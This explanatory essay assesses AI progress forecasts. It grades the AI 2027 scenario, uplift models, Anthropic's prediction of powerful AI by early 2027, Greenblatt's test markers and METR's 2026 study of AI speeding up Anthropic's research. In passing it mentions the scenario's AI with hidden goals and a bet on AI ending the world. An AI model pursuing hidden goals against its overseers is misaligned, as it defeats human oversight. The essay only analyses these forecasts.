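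Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, was well behind the scenario, which has AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. By February, the group had decided that its uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the scenario's starting value.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories, such as computing power, and then across them, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, and most of those were roughly on schedule. If all seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight would need an average pace of 53% to give an overall mean of 75%. If those eight formed four equally slow categories, the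 average across all five categories would be 62%.

The group preferred to average by category because it is more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power will be available. That is a sensible reason, but using 84% instead of 65% would make the date for coding automation about seven months earlier, moving it from December 2027 to around the start of May 2027.

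In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate from 65% to between 70 and 90%. AI had been improving quickly, but the group had also changed what it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable when measuring the current pace, but it means the two grades cover different predictions, so the rise doesn't measure how much AI sped up.

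The largest error among the remaining numerical predictions was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group used. The scenario's most obvious miss was its prediction that China would begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and gather its computing power in one zone. The group had seen no sign of this. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the best Chinese and American models, which it put at six months. The group cites an estimate of about seven months.

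A reader in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions. About a year after publication, the count was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Leaving out the predictions that can't be tested yet raises the share to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. These shares can't confirm or contradict the group's 65%, because they measure how many predictions are doing well, not how fast AI is moving. The tracker also shows that most predictions about AI's abilities were behind schedule but some about security were ahead, which an average would hide. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year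 before the scenario expects such hacking ability.

### The uplift model of August 2026

The August update also introduced a new way to forecast the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's earlier model depended on the time horizon an AC would need, which nobody knows. The new model extrapolates the trend in coding uplift.

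An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this amount doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is now *u*, an AC needs an uplift of *U*, and the doubling time is *T*, the wait is

*T* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

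The current uplift is very uncertain. METR's study of software developers found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a spring 2026 survey. The doubling time is also uncertain, and Kokotajlo considered 3.5 months before choosing 5.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
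|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months (May 2029) | 23 months (July 2028) |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 months (May 2028) | 15 months (November 2027) |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 months (September 2027) | 9 months (May 2027) |

An uplift of 1.2 today with the faster doubling time gives almost the same date as Kokotajlo's estimates, so a low uplift today doesn't rule out an AC in 2028. The required uplift matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

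The shorter doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was better than expected from Anthropic's long-run trend. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a different kind of average, so part of the rise may come from the change in method.

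A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that a large speedup doesn't show that AI can work without people. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's coding instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their usual speed. The uplift is 20, but the company can't finish anything without its engineers. The full model is meant to account for this by estimating how the share of tasks that AI can do will grow, but you can't tell from an uplift figure alone whether the last 5% will be easy or hard to automate.

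Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had made each forecast. The same forecasters chose the inputs to all three and, according to the update, may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

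### How the forecasts moved

The group forecasts several milestones, and the table lists two of them separately. The group usually uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates are medians, taken from the AI Futures Project up to January 2026 and from its quarterly updates after that.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, TED-AI | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC |
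|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

During 2025 both forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Comparing Kokotajlo's AC median of November 2027 with the 2028 date he gave in April 2025 would exaggerate any move towards earlier arrival, because the 2028 date was for TED-AI, a much harder milestone. Comparing it with a date for the superhuman coder would also exaggerate any such move, because that milestone is still somewhat more demanding than the AC.

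AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons for the April change. The first is METR's newer measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. The second is Kokotajlo's judgement about what an AC requires. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate.

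The medians leave out most of the disagreement. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave Kokotajlo's 80% range for the AC as January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070. The two had similar evidence and used the same model, but Lifland put much more weight on problems the model might have missed, such as a shortage of training data.

### What early successes say about the later predictions

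Many people who doubted the scenario still expected 2025 and 2026 to go much as it described. One sceptical reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* said that his technical expectations began to differ significantly from the scenario only in early 2027, when, in the scenario, AI no longer needs people to do AI research. Correct predictions about 2025 barely help such a reader choose between the scenario and his own view.

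Suppose a listener gives the scenario's view of AI research a 30% chance of being right. If the early results were 60% likely on that view and 50% likely on the sceptics' view, seeing them would raise the listener's estimate only to 34%. A result that was 50% likely on the scenario's view and 10% likely on the sceptics' would raise it to 68%. It is hard to find predictions that separate the two views this sharply and also resolve early.

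Benchmark scores offer a partial way to grade a scenario before its end date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI notes that someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. It cites this doubt as a major difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company that wants to automate all work.

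Kokotajlo and colleagues made a similar distinction when they published the scenario. They based their predictions through the end of 2026 largely on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. Their later predictions depend on AI speeding up its own development, and they called this period much less predictable. In the scenario, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between ten weeks and five years. Knowing that the earlier trends have moved at 75% of the scenario's pace doesn't narrow that range much.

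Uplift is the most direct measure of this. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 once the superhuman coder arrives. If real uplift followed that path, sceptics would find it much harder to explain away than a high test score. But in August 2026, estimates of coding uplift ranged from 1.04 to 4, and coding is only one part of the research.

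Even good uplift data would leave the rest of the scenario mostly untested. The theft of a model, the AI's hidden goals and the government's response depend on different assumptions, and OpenAI earning $20 billion is almost no evidence for or against any of them.

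## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

A month before *AI 2027* came out, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by about early 2027. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Amodei sees models that the public doesn't, but his company's value depends on what people expect from AI.

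### What Anthropic forecast

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, had used "powerful AI" for something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In March 2025 Anthropic listed what such an AI would be able to do:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering
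- use everything that a person working at a computer can use, such as text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
- work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic was firmest about the date when it announced its recommendations to the government, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the recommendations themselves, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but "could" is compatible with 25% or less. Anthropic was more confident about a later deadline in the same document, where it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

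In an interview that month, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he was "70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or maybe four years. Four years runs to March 2029, so someone could hold this view and still think early 2027 less likely than not.

### How Greenblatt made the forecast testable

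In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a way to grade the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He started by working out which jobs an AI of this description could take over:

- It could do all or nearly all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would.
- In most scientific fields, it could do nearly all the remote work of any one company or laboratory.
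- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might be enough computing power for only about a quarter of that work in the United States at once.

He then set the deadline at the start of July 2027. "Early 2027" most naturally means the first four months of the year, but he allowed six. If AI obviously can't do any of these things by then, the forecast has failed. AI research should be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside AI companies, because those companies will automate their own work as soon as they can. Since Anthropic gave no probability, he assumed it meant about 50%.

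Greenblatt also worked out what people should see along the way. He based this on the scenario in *AI 2027*, where AI reaches this level around September 2027. In October 2025, he judged that real AI was where the scenario had put it in June 2025, 27 months before reaching that level. Arrival in March 2027 left only 17 months, so he compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the scenario's time.

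| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Usually completes tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Usually completes tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Usually completes tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Nearly all research engineering |
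| February 2027 | – | Nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

A speedup of 3 means that AI helps the company as much as having every research engineer work three times as fast at everything, including meetings. Anthropic never endorsed Greenblatt's markers. The markers also depend on fairly smooth progress, so a sudden breakthrough could still produce powerful AI by early 2027 even after several were missed.

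### Why he gave it 6%

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require much faster progress than existing trends implied. METR's long-run trend implied that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take people 16 hours. He expected AI to do worse on ordinary tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, but the timeline required AI to be doing nearly all research engineering by then.

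AI could beat the trend by speeding up its own development, but Greenblatt thought this would happen too late for the early 2027 forecast. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A major breakthrough could also beat the trend, but he thought such breakthroughs happen roughly once a decade.

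Even automated engineering might not lead quickly to powerful AI. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best, and the last few skills may be unusually hard to train. Greenblatt thought the gap could plausibly last one to four years.

The objection he found most persuasive was that AI could hardly do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier and was now fairly good at it, so another 18 months might be enough. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. His median forecast for that date was that AI would be making engineers 1.75 times as fast and typically completing tasks nearly a day long.

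### The markers in December 2026

AI progress was about eight months ahead of Greenblatt's own forecast. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated that AI was speeding up research engineers at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.75. He had forecast that speedup for December, and it almost exactly matched the timeline's marker for March. METR's chart also reached 16 hours in May, when he had forecast December.

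The later markers are harder to check. In August, the AI Futures Project cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was speeding up all AI research labour by a factor of 1.7. In April, he had estimated a factor of 1.75 for engineers and 1.55 for all staff. If that ratio still held in August, engineers were working about twice as fast as they would have without AI, which is well short of the June marker.

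METR's November estimate suggests a much larger speedup. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports, METR judged that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the gain. Greenblatt's April formula shows what this would require. If AI speeds up staff by a factor of *X*, overall progress speeds up by

1/3 + (2/3) × *X*^0.55.

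The 1/3 is the part of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. For AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.8, *X* has to be about 4, which would put Anthropic roughly on the timeline's schedule. But Greenblatt thought the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the required *X* would then range from 14 down to 3.

The evidence on task length is less favourable to Anthropic's forecast. OpenAI's October data implied a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on the company's own research tasks. Greenblatt's markers use the times of engineers new to the task, who might need up to ten times as long as a specialist. Even multiplying the horizon by ten gives less than three working days, while the September marker was many months. Anthropic's models may do better. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude succeeded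 on 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the results, and the figure doesn't show how long the tasks would take people.

AI is ahead of the timeline on large projects that a program can check. In the timeline, AI rebuilds a compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run, in October or November 2026. Redwood Research reported in the spring that Claude had already written a C compiler almost entirely by itself, though this was an easier project than the Rust compiler Greenblatt had named.

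The clearest miss is the December marker, which predicted that AI would do nearly all research engineering. The forecast itself can still come true, but within about seven months AI would have to go from failing most of OpenAI's half-day tasks to doing all AI research.

Greenblatt wrote in advance that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15% if AI was on the timeline's path in June 2026. If progress instead fell between his forecast and the timeline, as the direct estimates suggest, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, while Anthropic should probably expect it later.

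He moved his dates earlier. In October 2025 his median for full automation of research engineering was around the start of 2032. By April 2026 his median for an Automated Coder, a weaker milestone, was about 2030. His median was early 2031 for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He said that if he came to believe AI was already making Anthropic's staff four times as fast, those two medians would fall to about 1.3 and 2.5 years away. METR's November estimate is roughly the kind of evidence he had in mind.

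Anthropic's leaders have moved the other way. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which could mean mid-2028. According to *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, an AI-written news item from gentic.news, co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2027 at about 30%. A grader should still use the original forecast's date.

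### Did AI write 90% of the code?

The deadline for Amodei's forecast about code was September 2025, six months after he made it. He had also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Within days of that remark, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported it without the "may".

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. He also didn't define "writing". Engineers merge some code into the company's shared codebase, where others use it, and run other code once and throw it away. The answer depends on which code counts:

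| What counts | Autumn 2025 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 80% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate |
| All professional software | Far below 90% | – |

Greenblatt's autumn figures for Anthropic come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. The later figures come from Anthropic itself. It considers its 80% figure conservative because its software misses some of Claude's code and because people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand. The true figure for merged code may therefore have reached 90% by May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

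Most people take the code an engineer has "written" to mean code that the company kept. By that measure Amodei's forecast failed, and it failed by more if it covered other companies. The best case for him is that AI wrote about 90% of all useful code at Anthropic roughly on time, and 90% of the merged code on some teams.

Amodei did not concede this. In an interview that October, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers, then added that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. In February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said it had come true "at least at some places".

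Amodei also called it "a very weak criterion", which is fair because AI can cheaply produce a lot of code that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. Its share of the lines can therefore rise much faster than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Amodei's harder criteria include AI doing 90% of a software engineer's whole job and, eventually, a 90% fall in demand for engineers.

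Greenblatt treated the missed prediction as modest evidence against Amodei's views on AI coding. He interpreted Amodei as giving the prediction about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, and judged that his own view had made a miss a little more than twice as likely as Amodei's had. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Greenblatt on AI coding by slightly over two to one. Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei would not admit the error, since Anthropic may need people to believe its warnings later.

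### Inside knowledge and financial interest

Company leaders can base forecasts on models the public hasn't used. METR's investigators saw three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. This access is an advantage mostly for short-term forecasts. If a company's best model is six months ahead of the public ones, its leaders know now what outsiders will learn in six months. That helps a lot with a forecast for the coming months, but much less with one about two years away, like the one Anthropic made in March 2025.

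Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, although many of their colleagues work with the same models. The early date must therefore have depended partly on how the two men interpreted the evidence.

Anthropic's leaders also gain if people believe their forecast. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published its June report on AI building AI. In its March 2025 recommendations, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI and more use of AI in government, all of which are easier to justify if powerful AI is near.

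A motive reduces the weight of testimony because it gives the speaker a reason to say the same thing even if it is false. Suppose a listener gives powerful AI by mid-2027 a 10% chance before hearing from a company leader:

| Chance the leader forecasts it if it is coming | Chance the leader forecasts it if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |

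In the last row, the leader is equally likely to make the forecast whether it is true or false, so the listener learns nothing from it and stays at 10%. A motive to exaggerate can at most make the forecast uninformative. The forecast would be evidence against powerful AI, and lower the estimate below 10%, only if the listener thought the leader was more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

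A sincere belief can also come before the financial interest, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to start AI companies. Founders would therefore tend to forecast early dates even if none of them exaggerated. And a financial motive doesn't weaken evidence that others can check. Greenblatt trusts precise figures in Anthropic's technical reports more than Amodei's remarks in interviews, because the company has more safeguards against errors in the reports. But outsiders can't check all the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that it could help other AI developers.

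### Bets as a test of confidence

A bet makes it costly to overstate one's confidence. Suppose one person gives powerful AI by July 2027 a 50% chance and another gives it 6%. A ticket that pays $100 if it arrives by then is worth $50 to the first and $6 to the second. If the second sells the ticket to the first for $28, each expects to gain $22. Someone who claims 50% but won't buy the ticket at $28 may not believe the claim.

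Someone might also refuse the bet because the two don't trust each other to settle what counts as powerful AI, or because $22 isn't worth the trouble. For the head of an AI company, any ordinary bet is tiny compared with shares in the company, which already pay off if AI succeeds. Those shares are a poor test of a forecast date, though, because they can rise if investors merely believe in it.

A company's spending is a better test of whether it believes its forecast, and the February podcast discussed whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expects powerful AI so soon. But cautious spending doesn't prove that the forecast is insincere, because a company that sees a 50% chance of early arrival could go bankrupt if it spent as though early arrival were certain.

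An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work because nobody could collect, so the sceptic has to pay first. The person who expects extinction then repays more if it doesn't happen. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

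Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 50%, because the expected repayment is then $100. But $100 invested at 2% above inflation would grow to about $129 over the 13 years, which lowers the break-even probability to about 35%. At 5.5% above inflation, it would grow to $200, the full repayment. Someone who normally borrows at a higher rate could therefore accept the bet as an ordinary loan, even if they thought the catastrophe was impossible.

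To benefit from the money, the person expecting a catastrophe must also spend it before the catastrophe. They gain almost nothing from being paid early if they set aside enough to repay the debt, but spending it all may leave them unable to repay if the world survives.

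## The November 2026 forecast: automated AI research in 2027

Greenblatt and Anthropic's leaders disagreed about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and outsiders had little evidence to judge who was right. In August 2026 Anthropic let four METR researchers study its internal data. METR published its findings on 5 November, and five days later the AI Futures Project used them to forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

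### What METR measured

The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR's main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic adapted the index from one by Epoch AI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

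METR's overall judgement was similar but less certain. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for the chance that the index is misleading, as well as for noise in the scores.

The result depends on models the public has not used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speedup of 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that AI made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise progressed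 at its old pace.

The speedup also depends on the period METR uses as a baseline. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the rate in those years, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index may also exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

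METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute, the computing power used to train its models. It guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It also thought other causes had contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025.

The most dramatic evidence came from informal polls on the company's Slack. In October, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a company doesn't speed up as much as each employee does, because employees still wait for experiments and for one another.

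METR had other reasons for caution. In a review that May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. In METR's own survey (2026), AI users reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated such gains before.

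The 80% guess matters because only the part of the speedup that comes from AI can feed back into faster research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the gain is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI Futures Project uses. Other plausible inputs give very different results:

| Total speedup | AI causes 50% of the gain | AI causes 80% of the gain |
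|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose the removal and that its findings depended on the missing material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what was driving the speedup would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster. He accepted that withholding this made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

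METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this dependence makes critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic. METR's report is some evidence against a bias in the company's favour. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large speedup, so they were not simply confirming what they already thought.

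Even with full access, the researchers were unsure how to interpret what they saw. They found no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and weren't confident in that conclusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR also thinks the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones.

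### From a speedup to a date

Lifland and colleagues estimated that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI put this part of the *AI 2027* scenario five months ahead of schedule. This estimate and the AI Futures Project's earlier finding that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace can both be right, because they measure different things. The earlier figure averaged many predictions, including revenue and benchmark scores, while the new one covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress.

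A 1.7-fold speedup in progress also requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. By Greenblatt's formula, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it likely in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. They reached their dates for SAR in several ways:

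| Method | Main evidence | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff productivity | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI can do | Anthropic's graph of its own automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity per point on a capability index | Self-reports, or the assumption that automation began within the past year | December or July 2027 |
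| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | The assumption that better software alone can sustain the feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. Without it, AI that writes perfect code would still need people to choose which experiments to run.

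The full model gives the earliest date because it assumes that AI will speed up research further as it improves, which most of the simple methods leave out. The February date moves later if the model must also match a second estimate, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. This is because AI's contribution has then been growing more slowly than in a typical run that matches the November estimate alone.

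### Why the agreement is weaker than it looks

Five of the six methods can give a date in 2027, but they aren't independent. The full model starts from METR's estimate, and the research-taste method takes its recent pace from the same study. METR's calculation uses Anthropic's benchmark scores, and the methods based on productivity and automation also use what Anthropic and its staff report. Davidson's model is different, but it assumes the feedback that sceptics dispute.

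If the results of six methods have an average correlation of 0.8, the formula for effective sample size gives 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2 independent forecasts. The 0.8 is a guess, but a high number is reasonable because one error can shift several of the dates together. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the speedup is smaller than it looks and those dates all move later.

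Evidence from other sources would help more than another method. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but it attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, rather than to AI doing AI research.

An earlier model shows how much the choice of inputs matters. In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, with only eight parameters, in METR's *Notes*. His version predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

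### The under-4% surprise

Less than three months before the November forecast, the group had run its model with each forecaster's inputs. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Either an unlikely event had happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high.

Suppose the old model is right, so the chance of a speedup that large is 4%. Suppose also that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 20% of the time if it wasn't. Of 1,000 cases, METR would report a large speedup correctly in 32 and wrongly in 192. Someone certain of the model should therefore give a reported speedup only a 14% chance of being real.

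But nobody should be certain of the model. Suppose a rival model gives a speedup that large a 40% chance, and a listener starts out trusting the two models equally. After METR's report, the probabilities are:

| | Large speedup is real | METR's estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Old model is right | 5% | 29% |
| Rival model is right | 48% | 18% |

The listener now gives the old model a 34% chance of being right, down from 50%, and gives the large speedup a 53% chance of being real. So the surprising report is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. A listener who started with 90% trust in the old model would give the speedup only a 25% chance of being real. A listener who trusted the models equally would give it an 82% chance if METR would report a large speedup by mistake only 5% of the time. These inputs are invented, but they show why people who read the same report can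 reasonably reach different conclusions.

The group's full-model calculation assumes that METR's estimate is correct. It keeps only the few simulated futures that match the estimate, so it can't show that the estimate was wrong. It also puts a lot of weight on futures that were originally unlikely under the model, including any that match for the wrong reason.

In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's finding that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish also reported METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. AI could have good taste and still need help with other parts of the work, but testing its research ideas against those of ordinary researchers would show whether the February date deserves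 much weight.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published data that allow a partial check from a different company. Before developers teach a model to follow instructions, they pretrain it to predict the next piece of text, called a token. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a 37% chance would have a loss of 0.99.

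OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code. The second row below converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct token.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Model that began producing major mathematical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 37% | 40% | 47% |

The loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the years before. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, predict that each further reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of computing power than the one before. The fall should therefore have slowed unless computing power grew faster or OpenAI's methods improved.

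The acceleration looks so steep partly because there was little earlier progress to compare it with. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time OpenAI improved its models mostly through later stages of training, especially by teaching them to reason. The loss doesn't measure those improvements, so the graph exaggerates how much AI progress as a whole has sped up.

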